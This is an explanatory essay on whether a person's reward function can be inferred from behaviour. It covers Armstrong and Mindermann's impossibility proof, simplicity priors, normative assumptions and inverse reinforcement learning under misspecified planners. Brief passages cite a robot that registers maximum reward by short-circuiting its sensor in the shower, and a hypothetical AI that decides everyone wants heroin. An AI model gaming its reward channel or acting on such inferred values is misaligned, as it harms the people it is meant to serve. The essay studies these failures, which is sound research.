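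The weights are a problem, however, because someone has to set the exchange rate between the two rewards. Multiplying all of controller 2's numbers by ten doesn't change its choices, but the totals become 1 for A, 10 for B and 8.8 for C, so B replaces C as the best option. When controllers take turns, their choices don't reveal the exchange rate, and we have no reason to prefer one set of totals to the other.

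A weighted sum also fails to describe an agent whose controllers take turns. With a weight of $w$ on controller 1, option A scores $w$, B scores $1-w$ and C scores 0.8. An agent that maximises the sum could pick both A and B only if they tied, which requires $w$ to be one half. Both would then score 0.5, and C would beat them. So the agent's behaviour doesn't maximise any weighted sum of the two reward functions. We would have to say that the agent pursues the sum badly, even though neither controller uses it.

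Even when the brain computes a weighted sum across controllers, the weights can change with practice, stress and the stakes. If the weights are part of the reward function, a person's reward function changes whenever they are tired or in a hurry. If the weights belong to the planner, as in the mixture models, they measure how much influence each controller has, not how much its reward matters.

Value-free habits fit the sum worst. Adding habit strength to a planned value can give a total that predicts choices well, but habit strength measures repetition, so treating it as a reward means treating repetition as good in itself. Some people do enjoy their routines. But a driver who turns off towards an old address during a conversation does not enjoy the wrong turn, and the sum would still count it as partly worth making.

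## The proof that behaviour alone cannot separate reward from planner

Armstrong and Mindermann argued at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018 that, even if one reward function helps to produce everything a person does, no amount of watching that person would reveal it. The driver who turned off towards an old address gets home without trouble on most other days, but by this argument no number of trips would separate the driver's habits from the driver's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann give a short proof that any behaviour is compatible with every possible reward function. They then argue, partly by proof and partly by conjecture, that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

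### An observer who has seen everything

In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows far more than any real one could. This observer knows which situations the person can be in, which actions are open to them, and how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. The observer also knows the person's whole policy, so would learn nothing new by watching them further.

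The observer does not know how the policy came about. The person has a reward function $R$, with rewards between −1 and 1, and a planner $p$. Let $p(R)$ be the policy that the planner produces from the reward function. If $\pi$ is the policy the observer sees, a pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with it when

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer has to work out which of the compatible pairs is the person's own.

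Pigeons will peck a lit key even when each peck cancels their grain. For simplicity, this example assumes a bird that pecks every time. Most people would say that it wants the grain and has a planner that approaches signals of food. An observer who assumes that the bird maximises its reward would say that it likes pecking more than eating. Both combinations of reward and planner fit the bird's behaviour.

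### Every reward function fits

The first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R)=\pi$.

To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then it returns $\pi$ when it receives $R$.

The proof still works if we exclude planners that ignore the reward, on the grounds that they aren't really planners. For example, a planner could maximise every reward function except $R$, and return $\pi$ when given $R$. This planner responds to the reward, and when paired with $R$ it still fits the behaviour.

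Suppose the pigeon has one situation (the key is lit) and two actions (peck or withhold), and each action has a reward of −1, 0 or 1. There are then nine reward functions. A planner assigns one of the two actions to each reward function, so there are $2^9 = 512$ planners. For each reward function, $2^8 = 256$ of these planners choose pecking, because their choices for the other eight are unrestricted. An observer who starts by treating all pairs of reward function and planner as equally likely therefore gives each reward function a probability of one in nine, both before and after learning that the bird pecks.

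The observed behaviour rules out half of the 4,608 pairs of planner and reward function. If the planner takes the action with the higher reward, pecking can't have a lower reward than withholding, and if it takes the action with the lower reward, pecking can't have a higher one. So the observer learns which reward functions are possible for each planner, but nothing about the reward function by itself.

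The two kinds of ambiguity that Amin and Singh describe are milder, because they concern an agent known to act optimally, and an experimenter can reduce the more serious kind by offering new choices. New choices would not help here, because the policy already includes the bird's response to every choice anyone could offer.

### The price of a wrong guess

Someone who wants to help the pigeon could cover the key, so that it can't peck and the grain arrives. Whether this is a kindness depends on the bird's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage from a wrong guess by regret, which is the difference between the reward that the best possible policy would earn and the reward that the chosen policy earns. Let $\sigma$ be the helper's policy, $V_R^{\sigma}$ the total reward that it earns according to $R$, and $V_R^{*}$ the most that any policy could earn. Then

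$$\text{Reg}(\sigma, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\sigma}$$

The second theorem is that, whatever the helper does, the regret in the worst case is at least half as large as the largest regret that any policy could have:

$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\sigma,R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\sigma'}\max_R \text{Reg}(\sigma',R)$$

The proof compares each reward function with its opposite, $-R$, which reverses the sign of every reward. Reversing the signs also reverses the total, so $V_{-R}^{\sigma} = -V_R^{\sigma}$. If we add the regret under $R$ to the regret under $-R$, the terms that depend on the helper's policy cancel:

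$$\text{Reg}(\sigma,R) + \text{Reg}(\sigma,-R) = V_R^{*} + V_{-R}^{*}$$

One of the two regrets must therefore be at least half of the right-hand side. The best policy under $-R$ is the worst under $R$, so the right-hand side is the gap between the best and worst policies under $R$, which is the largest possible regret under $R$. Choosing the $R$ with the widest gap completes the proof.

Suppose grain is worth either +1 or −1 to the pigeon, and going without is worth 0. Covering the key has a regret of 0 if the bird likes grain and 1 if it hates grain. Leaving the key uncovered has a regret of 1 if the bird likes grain and 0 if it hates grain. A helper who tosses a coin has an average regret of one half in both cases, which equals the bound. By the first theorem, the bird's behaviour rules out neither case, so a helper who has studied the bird for years can't guarantee a lower average regret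 than a coin toss.

This worst-case claim doesn't make it likely that pigeons hate grain, and a helper who thinks they almost certainly like it will usually do much better than chance. But the first theorem implies that the helper can't have formed this opinion from the pigeon's policy alone.

The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a study of artificial agents whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, so that it registers the maximum reward. The robot might conclude that the shower reward is false and bake cakes instead, but for all it knows the cake reward is the false one. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every kind of fault is possible, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent.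 Like Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, theirs reverses the true rewards. It then changes the fault so that the robot's readings stay the same, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann change the planner.

In the public conference reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann, one reviewer at first thought the two theorems identical. After reading the reply, the reviewer still saw little novelty in this part and advised putting more weight on the argument about simplicity. That seems right, because it is not very surprising that we can't learn the reward if we allow every conceivable planner. Theorems of this type, called no-free-lunch theorems, exist for many kinds of learning, but they don't prevent people from learning.

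### Preferring the simplest explanation

The usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour general relativity over this theory. We reject the angels by Occam's razor, because they complicate the theory without improving its predictions.

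In physics it doesn't much matter whether the razor is right, because the two theories make the same predictions and an engineer could use either. It matters more for preferences, because someone may act on them. A commenter on the post imagined an AI that sees how eagerly people seek heroin once they have tried it, and concludes that everybody wants heroin and makes the mistake of not starting. This theory could predict behaviour exactly as well as the ordinary one, but an AI that acted on it would do terrible harm.

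Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a given programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a string of a million random digits has high complexity because the program has to contain the digits. Let $K(p,R)$ be the complexity of a planner $p$ and reward function $R$ together.

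They then describe three compatible pairs that are simple but absurd, which they call degenerate.

- The indifferent planner, $p_\pi$, produces the policy $\pi$ whatever the reward, and the reward function is 0 everywhere. The person cares about nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The greedy planner, $p_g$, always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function, $R_\pi$, is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for everything else. The person never makes a mistake.
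- The third pair, $(-p_g,-R_\pi)$, is the second with both signs reversed. Its planner always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and its reward function is −1 for whatever the person does. The person gets everything wrong.

Six basic operations are enough to construct these pairs from any compatible pair.

| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | A planner $p$ | The pair $(p, 0)$ |
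| $f_2$ | A reward function $R$ | The pair $(p_g, R)$ |
| $f_3$ | A pair $(p,R)$ | The policy $p(R)$ |
| $f_4$ | A pair $(p,R)$ | The pair $(-p,-R)$ |
| $f_5$ | A policy $\pi$ | The indifferent planner $p_\pi$ |
| $f_6$ | A policy $\pi$ | The reward function $R_\pi$ |

In $f_4$, the planner $-p$ maps any reward function $R$ to the policy that $p$ gives for $-R$. Applying $f_3$, then $f_5$, then $f_1$ to any compatible pair gives the indifferent pair. Applying $f_3$, then $f_6$, then $f_2$ gives the greedy pair, and applying $f_4$ to that gives its negative.

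Each of these operations takes a few lines of code in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop over the actions that remembers the best one so far. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of the three constructions, nor $f_4$ by itself, lengthens a pair by more than $c$ bits. They call a language reasonable if they judge $c$ to be low enough.

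Their Proposition 7 is that in such a language the three degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs. The proof starts from the simplest compatible pair. Suppose its program is 10,000 bits long and $c$ is 50. The indifferent pair can be built from it with at most 50 more bits, so its complexity is at most 10,050, and the same is true of the other two degenerate pairs.

Every compatible pair $(p,R)$ has an opposite, $(-p,-R)$, which is also compatible and has nearly the same complexity (Proposition 8). The opposite is compatible because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. The complexities differ by at most $c$ because $f_4$ maps each pair to the other. So if one reasonable account of a person is that they love their children and show it imperfectly, another account, about as simple, is that they hate their children and are bad, though not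 perfectly bad, at harming them.

### Counting running time

One objection is that the degenerate pairs have programs that are short but slow. To choose between eight actions, the greedy planner looks up the reward of each, so the reward function runs the person's whole policy eight times, each time to check whether they would take that action. A measure that penalised slow programs might exclude these pairs.

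Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind. One adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, and the other adds the running time itself. Neither measure affects the indifferent pair, because its planner runs the policy once without using the reward.

For the greedy pair, the logarithm makes the penalty small anyway, since running the policy eight times instead of once adds only three bits. The other measure is a bigger problem for the proof, which here also assumes that the planner can read the program that computes the reward. The greedy planner can then take a shortcut. It checks whether the reward program has the form "1 for whatever this policy does, 0 otherwise", and if so it runs the policy once and takes the action the policy chooses. The result is only slightly longer and slower than the policy by itself. The same shortcut works for the negative pair.

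Limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward function separately doesn't help either. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and the other two have very simple planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would rule out all three pairs, but one could still use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest, adjusting the division until the complexities matched.

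### The pigeon's five explanations

The table gives five explanations compatible with the pigeon's behaviour. The first row has the explanation most people would accept, the last row has its opposite, and the other three are degenerate.

| What the bird wants | Planner | Reward for withholding (grain comes) | Reward for pecking (no grain) | Does covering the key help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | Pavlovian: approaches signals of good things | 1 | 0 | Yes |
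| To peck | Takes the action with the highest reward | 0 | 1 | No, it does harm |
| Not to peck | Takes the action with the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| Nothing | Pecks lit keys whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | It makes no difference |
| To avoid grain | Reversed Pavlovian: approaches signals of bad things | −1 | 0 | No, it does harm |

More experiments can't refute the second row, because its reward function, $R_\pi$, gives 1 to whatever the bird does in each situation. For example, pigeons leave a key alone if it signals an electric shock, even when a peck would cancel the shock. This rules out a reward for pecking in general, but $R_\pi$ also rewards leaving the shock key alone. Whatever the bird does in a new experiment is likewise added to the list of things it supposedly wants.

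The program for $R_\pi$ can contain a model of the Pavlovian bird instead of a list. For any situation, it works out what a bird would do if it wanted grain, disliked shocks, and approached or withdrew from their signals accordingly, then gives that action a reward of 1. So the second explanation is at most $c$ bits longer than the first, although a list makes it sound much more complicated.

Explanations that are all "among the simplest" can still differ greatly in probability. For the pigeon, the reasonable explanation may well be the simplest, with the others built on top of it. Simplicity priors, which give simpler hypotheses higher probability, usually halve the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it. If describing the reversed bird takes ten more bits than describing the ordinary one, the reversed bird is about 1,000 times less probable. A helper who trusted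 such a prior would cover the key, and would probably be right to do so.

Proposition 8 doesn't exclude this, because it limits the difference in length to $c$ bits without determining which pair is shorter. In a language where reversing signs takes one bit, the odds would be only two to one. No later observation of the bird could improve the odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

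### Whether the reasonable explanation is the complex one

The argument that simplicity misleads us about people therefore also assumes that a reasonable account of a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones. If it were 1,000 bits longer, a simplicity prior would give it almost no weight. Armstrong and Mindermann present this assumption as a conjecture. They define a reasonable pair as one that agrees with human judgements of rationality, but say they can't make this precise, since doing so would probably solve the whole problem.

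They give three reasons for the conjecture. One is that human mistakes are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for various goods, a bias known as anchoring. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this bias is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because in them people make either no mistakes or only mistakes.

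Knowing the policy also does not settle what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to Allais's gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. The order of questions in a survey can change what people say about their own values. A decomposition into reward and planner therefore reflects the person who made it as well as the person it describes.

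Finally, people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple rule that leads from behaviour to what someone really wants, without success.

None of this is conclusive. The human policy is extremely complex too, since a brain with billions of cells produces it. The reasonable pair has to be compared with the *shortest* program for that policy, and intricate biases don't show that the pair is more complex, because the shortest program has to reproduce their effects anyway. Perhaps the most compact way to describe what people do is to describe what they want and how they go wrong. The long failure to find a simple rule is also weak evidence, since physicists haven't found a complete theory of nature either, and we don't conclude that the true one is needlessly complicated.

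The point about disagreement is stronger. If many decompositions give the same policy and are about equally complex, singling out one takes extra information, and we would need some luck for the shortest to be the one we would endorse. This point also fits what we know about the three controllers. The most compact description of a brain might have separate parts for planning, cached values, repetition and built-in responses, with no part that neatly matches "the reward". This is still an expectation, because nobody has written such a description yet.

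The reviewers questioned this part of the draft most closely. One complained that it made strong claims about human behaviour without any human experiments, and that researchers already knew that simplicity assumptions often give good enough performance but don't guarantee finding the true reward. The second point is fair for systems that only have to match the person who demonstrated the task. The theorem matters more when a system uses the inferred reward to go beyond what the person did.

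The reviewer who saw little novelty in the regret bound also noticed that the draft didn't justify its assumption that the reasonable pair is complex even for someone who knows the policy, and asked for a limit on the size of the constant $c$. The limit matters because each bit added to $c$ doubles the number of programs short enough to count as "among the simplest". With a $c$ of 50 bits, about a million billion times as many programs qualify, so the description may mean little. The reviewer found the reply about the unjustified assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, but the final version still has no numerical limit on $c$.

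A further weakness is that complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable pair for a person is a single short word, while every program for a degenerate pair is very long. That language would not be *c*-reasonable for any small $c$. Armstrong and Mindermann could answer that whoever designed the language had to know which pair was reasonable, so the designer supplied the answer, not the razor. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who republished an earlier post by Armstrong on the same result, said that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the techniques that machine-learning engineers use to keep their models simple. He still thought it suggested that those techniques would fail too.

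### Agents that may have no reward

The proof assumes that a person consists of a planner and a reward function, so it can't show that people have no reward function. It also can't show that they have exactly one, since every policy can be decomposed this way, including that of an agent with two controllers that take turns. The result therefore concerns whether behaviour reveals a single reward function, not whether a person has one.

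An earlier post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, illustrates the difficulty with an agent that has two buttons. It presses the first button until somebody outside presses a switch, then presses the second until somebody presses the switch again. Even though we know its entire algorithm, we can describe what it wants in several natural ways. It might want to press the first button, in which case the switch resembles forcible brain surgery. It might want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from an obligation. Or the switch might change which button gives it pleasure.

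One reader of the post asked why the answer couldn't be "none", since a pen also stops writing when someone presses a button to retract the tip, and nobody asks about the pen's preferences. Armstrong replied that many human values behave like the two-button agent, because considerations that may have nothing to do with value push them one way or the other. The reader answered that an agent has a reward function in a substantial sense if it works by predicting the consequences of its actions and choosing those that score highest, as a chess computer does. One can still model other agents as if they had a reward function, much as one can model the solar system as if everything went round the Earth.

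This is close to the difference between the mechanism claim and the fit claim. If the pigeon's brain contains a prediction of grain that drives the pecking, then the first row of the table describes a mechanism and the row about loving to peck does not, although both rows predict the same pecks. The theorem shows that the bird's behaviour can't distinguish them, but someone who examined its brain would have more evidence. They would still need a reason to treat the prediction of grain, rather than some other quantity in the brain, as a measure of what is good for the bird.

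### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn by observation, which they call normative assumptions. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions need not be complex* defines these as anything that distinguishes between compatible pairs. One example is "The bird maximises its reward", which eliminates the first row of the pigeon table. Another is "Grain is good for a hungry bird", which eliminates every row except the first.

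Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that a description of how things *are* does not by itself imply anything about how they *ought* to be. In their comparison, the person's behaviour is the "is" and their reward function is the "ought". Inferring the reward function from the behaviour requires an assumption about how reward influences behaviour, which is an assumption about the planner.

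The comparison is partly right. A reward function represents how good things are for a person, so deciding which of their actions were mistakes is an evaluation, and no list of actions contains it. But mathematically, the problem is also one equation with two unknowns. If we know only that two numbers add up to ten, we can't work out either of them, and that isn't a normative problem. If a reward function really does exist in the brain, finding it is partly an ordinary problem of missing evidence. *Learning values, or defining them?* questions whether there is such a thing to find. It contrasts the radius of the Earth, which was there before anyone measured it, with a football match whose winner remains unclear to people who know everything relevant about the game. On this view, a procedure for inferring someone's reward function partly determines what that function is.

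*Normative assumptions* uses regret, in the everyday sense, to explain how a normative assumption can work as an extra rule for updating beliefs. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the person on the sofa wants the crisps and that they reach for them out of habit. Afterwards the person says they wish they had stopped. The complaint is part of the person's policy, and both reward-planner pairs are compatible with the whole policy, so the complaint alone leaves the odds at one to one. If the observer also assumes that people usually regret their mistakes, and not the things they wanted, the complaint might shift the odds to four to one in favour of habit.

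Such assumptions can be much simpler than the reward functions they identify. For example, a short program could scan an artificial agent's code for one part that scores possible histories and another that chooses actions by those scores. If it found both, it would return the scoring part as the agent's reward function. The program could be short even if the scoring part were millions of lines long. A human brain has no such clearly separated parts, so this program would find nothing in it, but a somewhat more complicated one might. Inferring human values may therefore not require writing them all down first.

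In *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong explains why the theorem seems so implausible at first. People can usually tell what a friend wants by watching them, the friend agrees, and the guess helps predict what the friend does next. Armstrong suggests that people read others with mental equipment that varies little from person to person, because evolution is lazy, and that they use the same equipment to read themselves. The friend's agreement is therefore less independent than it looks, since both people rely on the same assumptions.

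He expects this equipment to fail in unfamiliar cases, such as people who have radically altered their own minds, and to differ somewhat between cultures. He also thinks programmers use it without noticing. To build a clickbait detector, they collect headlines that people are likely to click on but wouldn't really want to read, and they adjust the program until its decisions look right. At both stages they rely on their own sense of what readers want, which works well as long as readers resemble the programmers and headlines resemble the ones they collected.

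Assumptions about the planner can also be too weak. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person acts almost optimally, which describes a beginner poorly. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume instead that the person is still learning and improves in one of two specified ways. For each, they prove either that certain methods of inferring the reward will succeed or that no such guarantee is possible.

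## The view that the reward can be recovered with a model of the person

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an observer who will consider any planner, meaning any account of how a person's reward function leads to their behaviour. If the observer assumes a particular planner, behaviour becomes evidence about reward. People who infer rewards this way know that their planner is a simplification. They hope that a roughly right planner will give a roughly right reward function, and that they can improve the planner as psychologists learn more.

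The alternative to recovering the reward is to copy behaviour without asking what it is for, which works as long as conditions stay the same. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who pointed out that people's decision rules change when government policy changes. A pattern fitted to old behaviour can therefore fail to predict what people will do under new conditions. A reward function might still apply, as economists assumed in the study of Danish car taxes that Rawat and Rust describe.

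The usual planner is noisy rationality, the softmax rule from the lever experiments, with slope $\mu$. A perfect maximiser only reveals which action is best, but a noisy chooser also reveals by how much, because the rule runs backwards:

$$Q(a) - Q(b) = \frac{1}{\mu}\,\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

Before the poisoning, our rat pressed the lever 95% of the time, and the natural logarithm of 95/5 is about 3. If we choose units in which a piece of good cheese is worth 1, the slope must be about 3.

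Researchers disagree about where the noise comes from. Economists usually assume that each action gets a small random bonus that the person can see and the observer can't. Under this assumption, the rat was right to leave the lever alone 5% of the time, perhaps because it had an itch. Many machine-learning researchers assume instead that the agent gets a reward for being unpredictable. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that with suitable units the two models produce exactly the same choices, so no record of behaviour can distinguish them. The ambiguity matters little here, because both models give the same reward for cheese.

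### What stays ambiguous with the right planner

Even an observer with the right planner can't fix the units or the zero point without a convention like the one about good cheese. A less obvious ambiguity is potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as follows. Give every situation $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Then change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

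$$r_2(s,a,s') = r_1(s,a,s') + \beta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor. Whatever the agent gains on entering a situation it loses again on leaving it. Over a whole sequence of steps, everything cancels except the potential of the starting point, and the agent can't change where it starts.

Suppose a rat's lever press fills an empty food tray and eating empties it. The discount factor is 0.9, a full tray has a potential of 1, and an empty tray has a potential of 0. The formula then adds 0.9 to the reward for pressing and subtracts 1 from the reward for eating, so it can turn a reward function that favours eating into one that favours pressing.

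| | Reward for the cheese-lover | Reward for the press-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Presses when the tray is empty | 0 | 0.9 |
| Does nothing when the tray is empty | 0 | 0 |
| Eats when the tray is full | 1 | 0 |
| Does nothing when the tray is full | 0 | −0.1 |

Both rats alternate between pressing and eating. Starting from an empty tray, each expects a total reward of about 4.7. If their choices are noisy, they also make the same mistakes equally often. But if an experimenter fills the tray overnight, the cheese-lover's total rises to about 5.3, while the press-lover's falls to about 4.3 because it has to clear away the cheese before it can press again.

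Cao and colleagues show how much freedom this leaves. They study an agent that is rewarded for unpredictability, with the strength of that reward, $\lambda$, known. Pick any function $v$ that gives a value to each situation. Exactly one reward function then produces both that value function and the observed policy $\pi$:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,v(s')$$

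The result follows from counting the unknowns. With 10 situations and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The policy gives only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves 10 numbers that can be chosen freely, one for each situation.

Many practical methods fill this gap implicitly. Cao and colleagues observe that some popular ones amount to setting $v$ to a constant, which treats the person as never looking ahead. An observer using such a method would conclude that a person who presses often likes pressing itself.

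One way to choose between the possible reward functions is to assume in advance that some action, such as doing nothing, always has a reward of 0. Kang calls this an anchor action and traces the approach to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar. The assumption would rule out the press-lover, for whom doing nothing beside a full tray has a reward of −0.1. But it would do so even if the real rat were the press-lover, so the assumption needs its own justification.

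### Watching in more than one environment

An experimenter can also change the environment, for example by disconnecting the lever. The cheese-lover then has no more reason to press than to sit still, but the press-lover keeps pressing.

Ng and Russell's theorem of 2000, which Amin and Singh restate, explains why this works in general. Suppose that rewards attach to situations, and write them as a list $R$. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of probabilities of moving between situations under the observed policy, $P_a$ the same table if the agent always took action $a$, and $I$ the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

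$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \beta P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The part $(I - \beta P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the value of each situation to an agent that follows the policy. The condition requires the next situation to be worth at least as much, on average, if the agent keeps to the policy as if it switches to $a$. Each condition divides the space of possible reward functions with a flat surface and rules out those on one side. A new environment adds more conditions.

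Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose how actions lead to situations can find the reward function, up to its units and zero point, using a small number of environments that grows only logarithmically. If the experimenter has to choose from a fixed list, picking the environment that looks most informative at each step does nearly as well as the best possible choice.

Cao and colleagues reach a similar result for noisy agents with just two environments. The reward function can be recovered up to a constant from two observed policies that serve it under different discount factors, or in environments where actions lead to sufficiently different places. A second environment doubles the number of unknown values, but the number of equations also grows with the number of actions, so there are usually enough equations to find the reward. They warn that if the environments are too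 alike, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the reward. An observer also cannot learn the rewards of situations that the agent never reaches.

These results assume that the agent adapts fully to each new environment, but a rat that presses a lever out of habit does not. When the experimenter disconnects the lever, the cached value of pressing is still high, so at first the rat presses much as before. An observer who assumes noisy rationality and stops watching early will conclude that the rat likes pressing for its own sake, and the extra experiment will have made the observer more confident of this wrong answer.

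### What a wrong planner does

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate work out exactly which mistakes about the planner an observer can make and still infer a reward accurate enough for its intended use.

Some observers only need to know which policy is best for the person. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will identify that policy correctly if, in every situation, the person has some chance of taking each action and takes the truly best one most often. The exact pattern of the person's mistakes doesn't otherwise matter. If these conditions don't hold, the observer can be wrong about the best policy.

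Other observers want to rank all policies, including mediocre ones, for example because they have to choose between two imperfect options on a person's behalf. They can safely assume noisy rationality only if the slope is the only thing they have wrong. An observer who assumes that the person chooses optimally must have the planner exactly right.

The poisoned rat shows what the first condition requires. The best action is to leave the lever alone, but the rat, with its mixture weight $w$ of 0.3, presses 77% of the time. An observer who assumes noisy rationality with a slope of 3 computes

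$$\frac{1}{3}\log\frac{0.77}{0.23} \approx 0.4$$

and concludes that poisoned cheese has a reward of +0.4. This observer would keep the cheese coming. With a mixture weight of 0.7, the rat would press 23% of the time and the observer would infer −0.4. The size would still be wrong, but the sign would be right. So habit does not always defeat the method. Here, it does so when habit has more than half of the say.

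An observer who confuses two standard versions of noisy rationality can infer the wrong reward. In the first, the person ranks actions by what they would earn if every later choice were optimal, then chooses noisily. In the second, the unpredictability model, the person also values having many options later. Suppose the slope is 1, and a person who will pick one cheese can go to a shop with one cheese worth 1 or a shop with three cheeses worth 0.5 each. In the second version, the shop with three cheeses is worth 0.5 + log 3, or about 1.6, so the person usually goes there. An observer who assumes the first version would wrongly conclude that those three cheeses are better.

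An observer who is wrong about how the person weighs the future can also infer the wrong reward. The person on the sofa gets +2 from the taste of crisps and −5 from heartburn three steps later. If their discount factor is 0.7, the heartburn counts for about −1.7, so they eat the crisps. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and optimal choice would infer that the heartburn is no worse than −2.7, since otherwise the person would have stopped.

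Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can cause a large error in the inferred reward. This happens because of potential shaping, whose terms cancel only at the right discount factor. If a situation has a potential of 1,000 and the observer's discount factor is off by 0.001, the mismatch leaves a spurious reward of 1 for entering that situation. They prove the same for errors about what actions lead to. They also show that a reward function learned in one environment may lead to the wrong policy in another, even if the two environments differ only slightly.

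These worst-case results show only that the inference goes badly wrong for at least one reward function, and potentials of 1,000 may be rare in real people. Skalse and Abate acknowledge the same limitation in a related theorem, which shows that tiny changes in the observed policy can completely change the inferred reward. Their proof uses agents who hardly care about anything, and one could exclude such agents in advance. Someone who takes the left-hand seat 51% of the time and someone who takes it 49% of the time have opposite preferences, but both preferences are so weak that confusing them matters very little.

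Some evidence also comes from simulation. According to Skalse and Abate, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tried many models of choice from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the model became more accurate, as defenders of the approach hope.

### Building the flaws into the model

If people have systematic flaws, one can write them into the planner. Most methods assume that people discount the future by a constant factor per step, but psychologists have long found that hyperbolic discounting fits people better, where an outcome $t$ steps away counts for roughly $1/(1+t)$ of its full value. On the sofa, crisps are then worth 2 − 5/4 = +0.75, so the person eats them. Ten steps earlier, they were worth 2/11 − 5/14, or about −0.18, so the person planned not to eat them. No constant discount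 factor can produce this reversal, because it would give crisps the same sign at both times.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer the rewards of agents that use an approximation of hyperbolic discounting. An observer who assumes this kind of planner can explain both the plan and the snack with one reward function, in which crisps taste good and heartburn is worse, whereas an observer who assumes the standard planner has to treat one of them as noise.

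A person's irrationality can even make their reward easier to infer, if the observer has modelled it. *Human irrationality* gives an example in which a person chooses a route near a hole, with prizes beyond it whose sizes the observer doesn't know. A rational person keeps well away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so the observer learns nothing about the prizes from their route. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the bigger prize, so an observer who knows the person is an optimist can infer which prize is bigger.

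Uncertainty can help in a similar way. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell study yes-or-no decisions where either choice could be a mistake. For example, if someone eats leftovers whenever the chance of spoilage is below 10%, and never when it is above, they treat falling ill as nine times as bad as wasting a good meal. An observer who only sees them eat fresh food and throw away mouldy food can't work out this trade-off. Laidlaw and Russell prove that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain. With enough uncertainty, an observer can identify the exact trade-off even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

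All of this depends on knowing which flaws a person has. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the flaws from data instead. They represented the person's planner as a flexible neural network and trained it to reproduce the person's choices. This gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But to make the planner learnable, they had to replace an exact planning algorithm with an approximate one, which lost far more accuracy than learning the flaws had gained. They recommend combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

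Learning the planner does not by itself get round Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because a network that can represent any planner can also represent the degenerate ones. Something other than the behaviour has to determine the planner first. One option is to train the network on tasks where the researcher knows the reward, such as a game for money, and then use it on tasks where the reward is unknown. This assumes that people plan the same way in both. That is doubtful for habits, because the influence of habit grows with practice and stress, and volunteers in a laboratory game have only just learned its rules.

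### People who are still learning

Another approach is to assume less about how people choose and more about how they improve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give two models of a hypothetical film-service user who tries a range of genres before discovering that they like thrillers best.

In the first, the user is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average reward they lose per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find out what the user likes best by guessing that it is whatever they chose last. The total loss from acting on this guess exceeds the user's own total loss by at most 1. But the observer isn't guaranteed to learn anything else about the user's preferences. For example, someone who likes comedies almost as much as thrillers and someone who can't stand comedies may both end up watching only thrillers.

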